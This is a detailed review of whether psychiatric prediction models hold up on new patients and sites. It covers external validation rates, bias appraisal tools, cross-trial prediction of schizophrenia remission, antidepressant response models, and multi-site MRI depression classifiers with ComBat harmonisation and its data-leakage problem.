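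### How often researchers do it

Published rates of external validation range from under 5% to about 30%, mainly because reviewers divide by different totals. *Implementing Precision Psychiatry* (Salazar de Pablo, Studerus and colleagues, 2020) searched the literature up to July 2019 for models of any psychiatric condition, including models based on brain scans and genes. Meehan and colleagues searched up to September 2020 but left out models that relied mostly on biological measurements. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (Caragață, Hnatiuc and colleagues, 2026) covered the literature up to January 2026 on wearable devices and body signals such as EEG and heart rate.

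| Review | Total | Externally validated |
|---|---|---|
| Salazar de Pablo and colleagues | 584 studies that developed a model | 27 (4.6%) |
| Salazar de Pablo and colleagues | the 89 of these that passed their screening | 27 (30.3%) |
| Meehan and colleagues | 308 models from 228 studies | 62 (20.1%) |
| Caragață and colleagues | 71 studies | 23% |

The percentages in the first two rows are based on the same 27 studies. To pass the screening, a study needed proper internal or external validation or a plan for putting a model into practice. This excluded 495 studies, so the 30.3% describes only the more careful studies, and the 4.6% is the better estimate of how often published models are tested externally.

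Meehan and colleagues' 20.1% is higher than the 4.6% partly because they counted models rather than studies, and counted a model as validated if a later paper tested it. They also left out brain-scan and genetic models, which may have contributed to the difference. The 23% for smart devices is the hardest to interpret. That review's themes include new sensors and the economic background, so some of its 71 studies may have had no model to validate. About two thirds of the 71 had fewer than 100 participants.

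None of these rates is high, and the external tests could be more varied. Twenty-four of Salazar de Pablo and colleagues' 27 studies tested the model in another centre or region, so very few tested it over time or in another kind of clinic. Forty-six of the 50 countries that supplied data for the models in Meehan and colleagues' review had high or upper-middle incomes.

Some developers have offered clinicians a model without testing it externally. One of the twelve studies in El-Sappagh and colleagues' table used assessments of 2,004 children to detect autism, developmental language disorder and global developmental delay. The model's accuracy was 78.3% in cross-validation, and the developers then built it into a web application that advises clinicians in real time.

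### What happens to the scores

Meehan and colleagues found AUCs for 49 models in both the original sample and a new one. The AUC was lower in the new sample for 38 of them (78%). Chance alone would have lowered it for about half, so the decline is not due to chance. The AUC was the same or better for the other 11 models, but only four of those had been tested on more than 100 people with the outcome.

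Only part of this decline is due to differences between patients. Of the 62 externally validated models, 38 had also been validated internally, and only 12 of those internal validations met the reviewers' standards. Many of the original scores were probably too high, and those models would have scored lower even on new patients from the same clinic.

*Artificial intelligence in mental health care* (Abu-Mahfouz, AlFehaid and colleagues, 2026) summarised 31 reviews. AUCs were typically between 0.80 and 0.88 in internal tests, while external or prospective results were scarce and usually lower. The paper did not formally assess the quality of those reviews, so its summary is rough.

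Burghoorn and colleagues looked only at externally validated models that predict treatment outcomes for people with mood, anxiety or psychotic disorders. They found 28 studies and could pool results for 28 models from 21 of them. The average discrimination was 0.72, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.46 to 0.89. One would expect the result for another model of this kind to fall within this range, which includes values below chance.

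Burghoorn and colleagues pooled AUCs with plain accuracies. With AUCs only, the average was 0.76 and the interval ran from 0.51 to 0.90. Both averages may be somewhat too high, because the pool used the best-performing model for each outcome when a study reported several. Models for depression did worse than models for other disorders. Only 11 of the 28 studies reported calibration, so for most of these models nobody knows whether about 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of recovery do recover.

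### Standards for reporting and appraisal

Researchers can't test someone else's model if the paper doesn't describe it fully. Salazar de Pablo and colleagues found that only 10.2% of the validated studies presented their model in full, and that almost half gave no details of it.

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published it to replace a 2015 checklist that was written mainly for regression models. A paper can satisfy the checklist by openly describing a bad study, so reviewers use a different tool, PROBAST, to judge whether the results can be trusted. It has four parts:

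- **Participants:** whether the people in the study suit the question.
- **Predictors:** whether the inputs were well defined and would be available when the model is used.
- **Outcome:** whether the researchers defined and measured it properly.
- **Analysis:** whether there were enough people, and whether the team handled missing data and validation correctly.

A high risk of bias in any one part makes the overall rating high. By this standard, Meehan and colleagues rated the development of 291 of the 308 models (94.5%) as being at high risk of bias. External tests did better, but most were still rated high (48 of 70, or 68.6%).

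The usual reason was the analysis, especially too few events for the number of candidate predictors. If 40 patients relapse and a team tries 10 predictors, there are 4 events per predictor. The median in the review was about 4, and the usual benchmarks are 10 or 20.

The 94.5% figure means that the models' reported performance may well be too high, not that nearly all of them are wrong. Meehan and colleagues also concede that letting the worst part decide the rating may make the literature look worse than it is, and that the criteria for events per predictor, which statisticians devised for traditional regression, may be unfair to newer methods. But they add that there is little evidence that machine learning handles small samples better.

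*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated the tool for machine learning. It now has 16 questions about how a team developed its model and 18 about how the team evaluated it, with a separate judgement for each part. This is an improvement because a team can build a model carelessly but test it well, or the reverse. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the new tool, the analysis part also covers data leakage.

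Early results with PROBAST+AI are no better than the old ones. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* applied PROBAST+AI to seven studies and rated the risk of bias as high in five and unclear in two. ChatGPT helped with the preliminary ratings, and human reviewers made the final ones.

### How much can one external test prove?

Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and they prefer to call the process "evaluation". In their view, one external test proves little, whether the model succeeds or fails, because it shows only how the model did with certain patients at a certain time, and the next clinic may be different.

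Studies of psychosis mostly support this view. In *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis*, Mok, Cheng and Chu (2025) reviewed 14 studies and counted four that had done external validation. Model performance fell in all four, but by very different amounts.

The largest drop was in a model that used cognitive tests to predict social functioning in people with schizophrenia. Its balanced accuracy was 78.9% in the training group of 70 patients and 59.3% in a test group of 54. Because the test group was so small, the 95% interval for its result is wide, roughly 46% to 72% if the two outcomes were about equally common. The drop is probably real, but the model could be anything from useless to moderately good.

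The cause is also unclear. The model may have overfitted to its 70 patients. The test patients were also taking part in a trial of social cognition training, which may have changed the outcome the model was predicting.

Another model, which predicted outcomes three and six years ahead, lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. It came from a study of 523 patients, and models tend to overfit less on larger samples. Its accuracy also had less room to fall, since it was only between 62% and 68%. In a third study, of 1,027 people with a first episode of psychosis, how well predictions held up in new data depended on the outcome. Predictions of who would return to work or education held up well, while predictions of quality of life did worse.

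A clinic considering a model mainly needs to know how well the model will work for its own patients. It can test this through local validation, which means running the model on its recent or incoming patients, without acting on the output, and checking the AUC, calibration and net benefit. Burghoorn and colleagues recommend examining the clinical setting closely even when a model has passed an external test. Meehan and colleagues think it may be unrealistic to expect any psychiatric model to work everywhere, and point out that other branches of medicine have many risk tools made for particular regions and populations.

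If the local results are disappointing, the clinic can often update the model instead of replacing it. From the least demanding change to the most demanding, it can:

1. shift the intercept, so that the average prediction matches the local rate;
2. rescale the predictions by the calibration slope, which in the example above would turn a 90% prediction into 75%;
3. re-estimate the weights of the individual predictors;
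4. add new predictors.

Meehan and colleagues argue that researchers should try this first. Researchers often discard a model that does badly on a new dataset and build another one for it. This leaves many competing models for the same outcome, most of them never validated.

Local validation and updating have limits too. The first two changes correct the probabilities but not the ranking of patients, so they can't help a model that ranks local patients no better than chance. The last two need much more data, and the updated model then needs testing on patients whose data weren't used to update it. A clinic that sees 30 relapses a year would need more than three years to collect 100 for a single test, and by then its patients and treatments may have changed.

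Small clinics will therefore have to rely partly on results from elsewhere. Similar results from ten varied hospitals would be fairly good evidence about an eleventh, but a good result from one hospital would not. Few psychiatric models have been tested in anywhere near ten places.

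## Do predictions of treatment outcome carry over to a new trial?

Antipsychotic treatment for schizophrenia is one of the few areas where researchers have tested similar models on many separate groups of patients. Johnson & Johnson shares patient-level data from its trials through a Yale University project, and two teams have used these data to predict which patients will be in remission after four weeks. Both found that a model's accuracy on its own training data is misleading, but they disagree about why the predictions failed on new patients.

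### Four tests on five trials

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used five trials that compared an antipsychotic with a placebo. One trial enrolled adults in a first episode of schizophrenia, two enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. Of the 1,962 patients, 1,513 had a symptom score at four weeks. Remission meant that eight core symptoms on the PANSS, a 30-item rating scale for schizophrenia, were all mild or absent.

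The team used 217 predictors, including symptom scores, psychiatric history, blood and urine tests, and terms that let a predictor count differently for patients on a drug and patients on placebo. Its main model was an elastic net, a regression that chooses its weights *w* to minimise

prediction error + λ × (α × Σ|*w*| + (1 − α) × Σ*w*² / 2).

The first sum pushes the weights of weak predictors to exactly zero, and the second shrinks large weights. The team tried 400 combinations of λ and α, kept the best, and ran four tests:

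| Trained on | Tested on | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | The same patients | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Nine tenths of a trial | The remaining tenth, in rotation | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| One trial | Each of the other trials | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Four trials | The fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The drop from 0.72 to 0.60 is overfitting. The further drop to 0.54 appears only when the model is tested on another trial. In the last test, the model was trained on more patients, and more varied ones, but this didn't help. The pattern was the same with random forests and with three other definitions of a good outcome. The 0.60 is probably a little too high, because the team seems to have tuned and scored the model on the same held-out patients.

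Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations but doubt each of them. The first is that patients may have differed too much between trials. At four weeks, 47% of the first-episode patients were in remission, compared with 24% of the older adults. But predictions also carried over poorly between the most similar trials. The three pairs of trials where predictions did carry over were all from the trials of adults, and even there the predictions did not carry over consistently when the outcome was defined differently.

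The data may also have lacked information needed to predict outcomes. The trials had nothing on patients' social circumstances, which earlier work had linked to outcomes in first-episode psychosis, or on how symptoms had developed over time. The researchers saw little evidence that brain scans or genetic data would improve the predictions.

Their third explanation is that outcomes depend on context, such as how a trial recruits patients or what its treatment protocol allows. These conditions are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on one trial can't learn their effect. However, large companies had run all five trials in much the same way. If context caused the failure here, predictions would probably carry over even less well between ordinary clinics.

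### Too many predictors?

Another possible cause is using too many predictors for a small sample, which can reduce accuracy even when the trials do not differ. Chance patterns in the sample lead a model to give useless predictors some weight, which adds noise to its predictions for new patients. As researchers add predictors, accuracy on these patients therefore rises at first and then falls, which statisticians call the peaking phenomenon.

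A very simple model shows roughly how large the effect is. It compares each patient with the average profile of each group and picks the closer one. If the groups are the same size and the *p* predictors are independent, its expected accuracy after training on *n* patients is about

Φ(*D*² / (2 × √(*D*² + 4*p*/*n*))),

where *D* is the true distance between the two average profiles in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A useless predictor raises *p* but leaves *D* unchanged. If *D* is 0.6, accuracy can never exceed 62%. Suppose that 33 predictors contain all the useful information and another 184 contain none:

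| Training patients | 33 predictors | 217 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 59% | 55% |
| 1,200 | 60% | 57% |
| 4,400 | 61% | 60% |

The loss depends on the ratio of predictors to patients. An elastic net can drop some useless predictors, but it will keep others.

*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on 18 placebo-controlled trials of risperidone and paliperidone, including the five that Chekroud and colleagues used. It used four-week outcomes for 4,634 patients (five-week outcomes in a few trials) and only 33 predictors: the 30 PANSS items, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or placebo.

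They pooled the patients and drew random training and test sets, the same sizes as in the test that left out one trial. Any trial could supply patients to both sets, so differences between trials could not explain a low score. With 33 predictors, balanced accuracy averaged 0.58 for an elastic net and 0.61 for a random forest. They then added enough simulated predictors, unrelated to the outcome, to match the number in the earlier study. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.54 for the elastic net and 0.53 for the random forest, about what Chekroud and colleagues had found.

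An excess of predictors could have caused the whole failure, but the simulation doesn't prove that it did. It treats all the extra predictors as useless, whereas some of the real ones may have carried a little information. The elastic-net results also don't distinguish between the two explanations, because all five of Chekroud and colleagues' scores fell within the expected range whether or not Hieronymus and colleagues added the useless predictors. The random forest gives somewhat better evidence, because two of its five scores were lower than expected from a model without useless predictors.

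The cross-validation results seem inconsistent with this explanation. Within a single trial, Chekroud and colleagues had 217 predictors and at most about 430 training patients, which is fewer patients per predictor than when they trained on four trials. If this ratio were the whole problem, the scores within trials should have been at least as bad, but they averaged 0.60. Choosing among 400 settings may explain part of that gap, and real differences between trials may explain the rest. Nested cross-validation within each trial would help show how much each contributes.

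### Seventeen trials to predict the eighteenth

Hieronymus and colleagues then combined five kinds of model. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.60 with 384 training patients to 0.63 with 4,384, a gain of only three points from more than ten times as many patients. The test patients came from the same 18 trials as the training patients. In a harder test on 1,508 patients from three other trials, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.68 as the training set grew.

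It is odd for a model to do better on unseen trials than on its own trials. The three new trials had no placebo group and a much lower dropout rate (13% against 31%), which may have made their patients' outcomes easier to predict. They also tested the same two drugs. The results show that predictions can beat chance in a new trial, but Hieronymus and colleagues concede that these trials are not an ideal test.

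The team also tested on each of the 18 trials in turn, after training on the other 17. It compared each score with the range it got by holding out similarly sized random sets of patients. If a new trial were no harder to predict than a random set of patients, about one score in 20 would fall outside its range. Two of the 18 did, which could easily happen by chance.

This is the best evidence against large differences between trials, but it could miss moderate ones. The smallest trial had only 98 patients with outcomes, so its balanced accuracy is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way. The largest had 471, which still leaves an uncertainty of about 5 points. A model could therefore lose several points in a new trial and still score within the range. Hieronymus and colleagues conclude only that differences between trials are not an insurmountable barrier, and accept that these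 differences may have contributed to the earlier failure.

### From chronic illness to a first episode

Two members of Chekroud and colleagues' team later worked on a more successful study. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) built one set of models on data from 594 Americans with established schizophrenia and another on data from 323 Europeans with first-episode psychosis, then tested each set on the other group. All the models used 91 predictors, including two cognitive tests, to predict outcomes at three months.

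| Outcome | Established schizophrenia: own group → other group | First episode: own group → other group |
|---|---|---|
| Remission (balanced accuracy) | 69.0% → 63.5% | 62.4% → 65.7% |
| Total symptom score (correlation) | 0.68 → 0.40 | 0.44 → 0.58 |
| Percentage change in symptoms (correlation) | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.14 |

Models trained on either group were only weakly able to predict a fourth outcome in that group, whether symptoms had fallen by at least 25%, and they failed in the other group.

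The remission result doesn't fit either explanation well. The predictions carried over even though the groups differed in continent, stage of illness and remission rate (30.5% against 67.8%). The first-episode models also had only 3.5 patients per predictor, fewer than the 5 to 6.5 in Chekroud and colleagues' test with one trial left out, so this ratio can't be decisive on its own. The choice of predictors and outcome probably matters too.

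The models were much better at predicting how ill patients would be than how much they would change. Someone with mild symptoms at the start is likely to have mild symptoms three months later, whatever the drug does, and a model can use this to predict remission. Coutts and colleagues tested for this by dividing the patients with established schizophrenia into four groups by initial severity. Balanced accuracy for remission was 60% to 62% in the middle two groups and 50% to 57% in the mildest and most severe. They take the middle groups' results as a sign that the model used more than initial severity. That seems right, but all four figures are well below the overall 69%, so initial severity probably accounted for much of the accuracy. Hieronymus and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own models.

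*Multivariable prediction of functional outcome after first-episode psychosis* (2024) used 338 patients from the same European trial and 226 from another study to predict how well patients would be functioning after a year. The predictions failed to transfer between the two groups, even though both were in the early stage of illness. Balanced accuracy was 65% to 66% within each group, but 50% to 56% when a model trained on one group was tested on the other. It was 72% when the researchers merged the groups and held out one site at a time for testing. That is an easier test, because the training data would usually have included other sites from the same study.

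### Antidepressants

Tests of this kind are rarer for antidepressants. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a systematic review, found only seven studies that tested a model on independent data or across sites. One of them, *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression* (Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025), used two trials of similar drugs. In a Canadian trial, 138 patients received escitalopram. In an American trial, 110 patients received sertraline and 115 received a placebo, and 60 of those who did not respond to the placebo later switched to sertraline. The models predicted whether depression scores would fall by at least half.

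A model with six simple predictors, such as age, employment and initial severity, had a balanced accuracy of 59% to 61% when trained on one trial and tested on the other. Zhukovsky and colleagues then added measures of how activity in one brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate, varies with activity elsewhere in the cortex. They report 63% to 71% for this model, but the 71% came from training and testing on different patients within the American trial. Between the two trials, the model's accuracy was 63% to 65%. This includes 64% for the model trained on American patients and tested on Canadian ones, which was not a fully independent test because the team had already used the Canadian trial to select the brain measures.

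That leaves the Canadian model's 63% and 65% on the two American sertraline groups. With 110 and 60 patients, these figures are uncertain by about 9 and 12 points either way. The model started with 366 predictors and only 138 patients, so if the result holds up, it is another sign that a model can transfer despite having many predictors and few patients. Replacing the scan with the change in each patient's depression score after two weeks of treatment was much cheaper and worked at least as well, with a balanced accuracy of 66% to 69% between the trials.

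### Could a clinician use these predictions?

Neither side in the schizophrenia dispute thinks the present models are good enough for clinical use. Chekroud and colleagues urge scepticism about any model not tested on an independent sample, and Hieronymus and colleagues call their own scores of 0.63 to 0.68 "far from being clinically useful".

They also broadly agree that routine trial data may not contain enough information to predict outcome. Hieronymus and colleagues simulated ten strong predictors, each correlated 0.35 with the outcome, among 90 useless ones. With 400 training patients, an elastic net reached 94% of the best achievable performance. With 50 very weak predictors, each correlated 0.05 with the outcome, among 450 useless ones, it reached 41% even with 1,600 patients. If any routine measurement were a strong predictor of remission, researchers would probably have found it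 by now.

Suppose that 35% of patients will be in remission at four weeks, about the rate in the 18 trials, and that a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.63. Of the patients predicted not to be in remission, 76% will not be, compared with 65% of all patients. Of those predicted to be in remission, 48% will be. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.68, these figures rise to 80% and 53%. The predictions are informative, but a clinician would rarely change a treatment because of them.

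Predicted probabilities also need correcting for each new setting. When Coutts and colleagues applied their established-schizophrenia model to first-episode patients, its predicted risks were off by 23 percentage points on average, mostly because it predicted too few remissions. Among patients with established schizophrenia, the model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one only when the clinician's threshold for acting was between a 50% and 90% risk of non-remission. For the first-episode model, the range was 30% to 40%. Coutts and colleagues conclude that their models are not ready for clinical use.

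Predicting who will recover is different from predicting whom a drug will help. To choose a treatment, a clinician needs to know how the same patient would do on each option. In Hieronymus and colleagues' trials, 36% of the patients who stayed on an antipsychotic were in remission at four weeks, but so were 31% of those who stayed on placebo. Zhukovsky and colleagues' simple model, trained on people taking escitalopram, was about as accurate for people on placebo (59%) as for people on sertraline (60% to 61%).

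Coutts and colleagues cite an economic argument that an accuracy of 60% could be enough. In *Stratified medicine in schizophrenia*, Jin, McCrone and MacCabe (2019) modelled a hypothetical test for patients whose first antipsychotic had failed. British guidelines call for a second standard drug before clozapine, which often works when other drugs do not but requires regular blood monitoring. Patients would go straight to clozapine if the test predicted that the second drug would fail. In the model, a test with 60% sensitivity and specificity saved £7,363 per patient over a lifetime and slightly improved quality-adjusted survival.

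However, very little of this benefit comes from the test's accuracy. Jin and colleagues assumed, from a study of 60 patients, that 62.5% of these people would respond only to clozapine and 16.7% to a second standard drug. Out of 1,000 patients, the test would send 567 straight to clozapine, including 375 of the 625 who needed it. Choosing 567 patients at random would include 354 of them. In the economic model, even a test with 0% sensitivity and 11.5% specificity, far worse than guessing, did better than current practice. Jin and colleagues point out that giving everyone clozapine at this stage might be better than using an inaccurate test, though good evidence on clozapine as a second drug is lacking.

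## Do brain-scan and EEG models work at other sites?

When a brain-scan or EEG model moves to another hospital, the measuring equipment usually changes, along with the patients and their treatment. Two MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) scanners can give different thicknesses for the same piece of cortex because their manufacturers, magnets or settings differ. Differences in recruitment also affect the data. In one international collection of depression scans, the average age was 15 at one site and 73 at another.

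*Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Sakai and colleagues, 2020) studies functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together. It calls differences due to equipment "measurement bias" and differences due to recruitment "sampling bias". The team's earlier work found that measurement bias affected connectivity more than depression did, and that sampling bias affected it about as much as psychiatric disorders did.

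### Learning the scanner instead of the illness

If every site contributed the same share of patients, these differences would mostly add noise. In practice the shares vary widely, as in two German cohorts from the same collection:

| Cohort | Depressed | Healthy | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIP-T0 | 310 | 919 | 25% |
| MPIP | 337 | 211 | 61% |

Suppose that a model learns only to recognise the scanner, so it labels everyone from the MPIP cohort depressed and everyone from the SHIP-T0 cohort healthy. It would be right about 337 of the 647 depressed people (52%) and 919 of the 1,130 healthy people (81%), for a balanced accuracy of 67%. Within either cohort, its balanced accuracy would be 50% because it assigns everyone the same label, and it would do no better at a third hospital.

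Splitting the data by person doesn't expose this shortcut, because the training and test sets each still include people from both cohorts. Researchers have to hold out whole sites to detect it.

### Depression with whole sites held out

Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, compared the two ways of splitting the data on the full collection from ENIGMA, a consortium that pools brain scans from research groups around the world. The collection covers 2,288 people with depression and 3,077 healthy people in 30 cohorts. The models received 152 measures per person: the thickness and surface area of 68 cortical regions and the volumes of 16 deeper structures.

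The team divided the data into ten parts in two ways. In one, every part contained people from all the cohorts. In the other, each cohort stayed whole, so the models always faced sites they had not seen. The team also ran everything again after applying ComBat, a statistical method for removing differences between sites. The model with the highest score, a non-linear support-vector machine, had these balanced accuracies:

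| Split | Original data | After ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| Sites mixed | 63.9% | 52.5% |
| Whole sites held out | 51.3% | 51.5% |

The other seven models performed similarly, and none exceeded 53% on unseen sites. With this many people, the standard error is only about 0.7 points, so there may be a real signal, but it's far too weak to use.

Site differences are enough to explain the 63.9%. A model that labelled everyone depressed in cohorts with an above-average share of patients, and everyone healthy in the rest, would reach a balanced accuracy of 67% across the 30 cohorts. Four cohorts contained only patients, so a model could classify everyone in them correctly just by identifying the scanner.

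Belov and colleagues checked whether their models could have relied on differences between sites to classify depression. A model trained to identify the site was much more accurate than the models trained to identify depression, and accuracy was highest for identifying the type of scanner. When the team took equal numbers of patients and healthy people from each site, balanced accuracy for depression with mixed sites fell from 61% to 53%.

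The shortcut can also make a subgroup look easier to diagnose than it is. For patients taking antidepressants, balanced accuracy was 56.0% with whole sites held out, compared with 71.6% with mixed sites. The higher figure could be mistaken for an effect of more severe illness or of the drugs.

The models may fail at new sites because the scans contain very little signal of depression. This looks more likely than the other possible explanation, that site differences hide a useful signal. When Belov and colleagues trained and tested models within a single site, which removed differences between sites, accuracies in the larger cohorts were only 50% to 55%. These models had fewer people to learn from, but the largest cohort still had 1,229.

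Richer data don't help much either. Winter, Blanke and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, trained and tested 2.4 million models on 1,801 people from a German research programme. They used scans of brain structure, activity and white-matter tracts, and a genetic risk score. Accuracies ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%, and the highest were probably partly due to luck because the team tried so many models. Results did not improve when the team combined all the types of scan or built separate models by age, sex or remission status. Even simulating perfectly reliable measurements made little difference.

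Belov and colleagues point out that Flint and colleagues did not address site effects, so some of the 61% accuracy of Flint's model may come from differences between scanners.

Bipolar disorder may be somewhat easier to detect from brain scans. *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders* covers 853 patients and 2,167 healthy people from 13 ENIGMA cohorts. Accuracy was 65.2% with data from all sites pooled and 58.7% when each site in turn was left out of training and used for testing. The accuracy of models for individual sites ranged from 45% to 81%, which small test sets could explain. The model was more often right about people who took anticonvulsants, so it may partly have detected the effects of the drugs, or whatever led doctors to prescribe them.

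### How ComBat removes site differences

ComBat came to brain imaging from genomics. For each brain measure, it assumes that

measured value = overall average + effects of known covariates + site shift + site scale × individual variation.

The covariates are characteristics whose effects the researchers want to keep, such as age and sex. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a regression across all the sites, allowing each site its own average, to estimate the overall average and the effects of the covariates.
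2. Subtract from each person's value what the regression predicts for someone of that age and sex, and divide by the standard deviation for the whole sample.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of these standardised values at each site. These are the raw estimates of the site's shift and scale.
4. Shrink the raw estimates. A site with 20 people gives a noisy estimate for any single brain region, so ComBat pulls it towards the average for all regions at that site.
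5. Subtract the shrunk shift, divide by the shrunk scale, convert back to the original units and add the predicted value back.

For the shift, the fourth step is

shrunk shift = *w* × raw shift + (1 − *w*) × average shift over all regions,

where *w* is close to 1 at a large site and lower at a small one.

For example, a woman's cortex measures 2.70 mm in one region. The regression predicts 2.50 mm for her age, and the standard deviation is 0.10 mm, so her standardised value is 2.0. At her site, the raw shift is 1.0 for this region and averages 0.6 over all regions. With *w* at 0.75, the shrunk shift is 0.9. If the scale is 1.25, her corrected value is (2.0 − 0.9) / 1.25 = 0.88, which converts back to about 2.59 mm.

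In the ENIGMA data, ComBat removed the site differences that models had used as a shortcut, as it was designed to, and models could no longer classify scans by site. Accuracy on unseen sites did not change, although Belov and colleagues had expected ComBat to improve the diagnosis of depression. Two more complex versions, ComBat-GAM and CovBat, did no better.

Belov and colleagues can't rule out that ComBat also removed real effects of depression. If researchers don't list diagnosis as a covariate, ComBat treats any difference in averages between sites as a site effect, including the part due to one site having more patients. But it leaves the difference between patients and healthy people within each site largely intact. In the SHIP-T0 and MPIP example, removing the site averages completely would shrink the overall difference between patients and healthy people by only about 12%, which is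 too little to make a useful signal useless.

### The leak in ComBat

Researchers can prevent that loss by adding diagnosis to the covariates, but this causes data leakage. ComBat then requires each test person's diagnosis to correct their scan, and the corrected scan carries information about that diagnosis.

Suppose the regression estimates that depression thins the region by 0.05 mm, and that two women of the same age at the same site, one healthy and one depressed, both measure 2.70 mm. With the shift and scale from the example above, the healthy woman's corrected value is 2.588 mm and the depressed woman's is 2.578 mm. Their original measurements were identical, so the 0.01 mm difference comes entirely from the label. Similar small differences appear in every measure, and a model can add them up.

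The leak is worse when sites have different shares of patients. ComBat keeps the part of each site's average that it attributes to diagnosis, so a site with a high share of patients looks more "depressed" in every measure, even if the estimated effects of depression are only chance. *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) concludes that when the classes are unevenly spread over sites, ComBat's gains come from this leak and not from better data.

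The paper proposes an alternative, PrettYharmonize. It corrects the data under different pretended labels, for example once as if the person were depressed and once as if they were healthy, and predicts from the subtle differences between the versions. It never needs the true label of a test case. On benchmark data, MRI scans and clinical records, it performed about as well as the leaky methods. It's surprising that it could match scores raised by the leak, so a test on psychiatric data with whole sites held out would be useful.

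Fitting ComBat to the whole sample without the diagnoses is a milder fault, because the correction uses the test scans but not their labels. Belov and colleagues avoided this too. They estimated the corrections from the training data, kept only the effects of age, sex and head size, and applied those estimates to the test data.

### What a new hospital would have to do

ComBat's saved estimates can't be used to correct scans from a hospital that was not in the training data, because they don't include a shift or scale for its scanner. The hospital has to supply some scans to estimate these before the first patient's scan can be corrected. With 25 scans, the standard error of the estimated shift is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The average differences between depressed and healthy brains are small, so an error of this size could be as large as the differences the model has to detect.

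It also matters whose scans the hospital uses. If it sends scans from its last 25 patients and most of them are depressed, ComBat will attribute some of the effects of depression to the scanner. Scans of healthy volunteers avoid this problem, provided the training data also include healthy people for comparison.

Travelling subjects are a better solution, though an expensive one. The same people travel to each site for a scan, so differences between their scans can't come from recruitment. Yamashita and colleagues used 411 scans of nine healthy men, taken at 12 sites. They fitted a regression that separately estimated each person's own connectivity and the effects of equipment, recruitment and illness, then subtracted only the equipment effect.

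Using travelling subjects doesn't scale easily to ordinary clinics, because they have to visit every new scanner. Yamashita and colleagues also note that a company can't add sites to a model's original dataset once a regulator has approved the model. Researchers can instead try to remove site information while training the model, as in domain-adversarial training.

### A depression marker that did better

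Yamashita and colleagues trained their model on 713 people, 149 of them depressed, from four Japanese sites. For each person, they calculated the connectivity between every pair of 379 brain regions, which gives 71,631 values. They used a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and trained it on equal numbers of depressed and healthy people of similar average age. They repeated this on different subsets to get 100 models, then averaged the models' outputs to make the final prediction.

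The team then tested these models on 521 people, 236 of them depressed, from five other sites, one outside Japan. The AUC was 0.74, with 72% sensitivity and 61% specificity. Overall, 66% of predictions were correct (rounded up to "approximately 70%" in the paper's abstract). Accuracy and AUC had been the same in cross-validation on the original sites, so there was no sign of overfitting. The diagnoses came from structured interviews and were also fairly reliable. Yamashita and colleagues cite agreement between raters (kappa) of about 0.64 to 0.74 for such interviews, much higher than the 0.28 in Kintsugi's slides.

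The main weakness is how the team prepared the new sites' scans. It had no travelling subjects there, so it used ComBat, with diagnosis and a depression score among the covariates. The leak matters when the share of patients differs between sites, and here it ranged from 25% to 71%. Correcting the new sites' scans this way significantly improved the model's performance on them, while correcting the original sites' scans with the travelling subjects did not improve performance within the original data.

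The leak may therefore explain some of the 66% accuracy, but probably not all of it. The model's weights were fixed before it was tested on the new patients. The leaked diagnoses could exaggerate a difference that the model uses, but they could not make the new patients differ from healthy people in the same direction as the original patients did. Across all the connections, the differences between patients and healthy people in the two datasets had a correlation of 0.49, which is hard to explain unless both sets of sites share a real signal. Repeating the test without diagnosis among the covariates would show how much of the accuracy remains.

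It's less clear that the signal is specific to depression. The model also classified 76% of people with schizophrenia as depressed. Among the patients with depression, its output was essentially uncorrelated with symptom severity. At the four Japanese test sites, 143 of the 185 patients were taking antidepressants. The team argues that the drugs don't explain the result, because the model correctly identified 21 of the 30 patients with milder symptoms, who took fewer of them. But 19 of those 30 were also on antidepressants, and the group is small.

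The model was fairly consistent across scanners, correctly classifying the nine travelling men as healthy in 84.5% of their scans on average. This test is easier than it sounds because all nine were aged 24 to 32 and the team had also used their scans to estimate the effects of the equipment.

A model that tells depressed people from healthy ones also has limited use in a clinic. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced clinician can do this without a scanner, and that telling depression from bipolar disorder is much harder. They see the marker mainly as a way to study the illness and guide treatment. Four of the team later planned a clinical study with the company XNef and several clinics in Hiroshima. *Examining the usefulness of the brain network marker program using fMRI* (Okada, Sakai and colleagues, 2023) sets out the protocol, which covers diagnosing depression and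 dividing patients into groups. The study is not randomised, so it could test the program's accuracy but would give weaker evidence on whether patients benefit.

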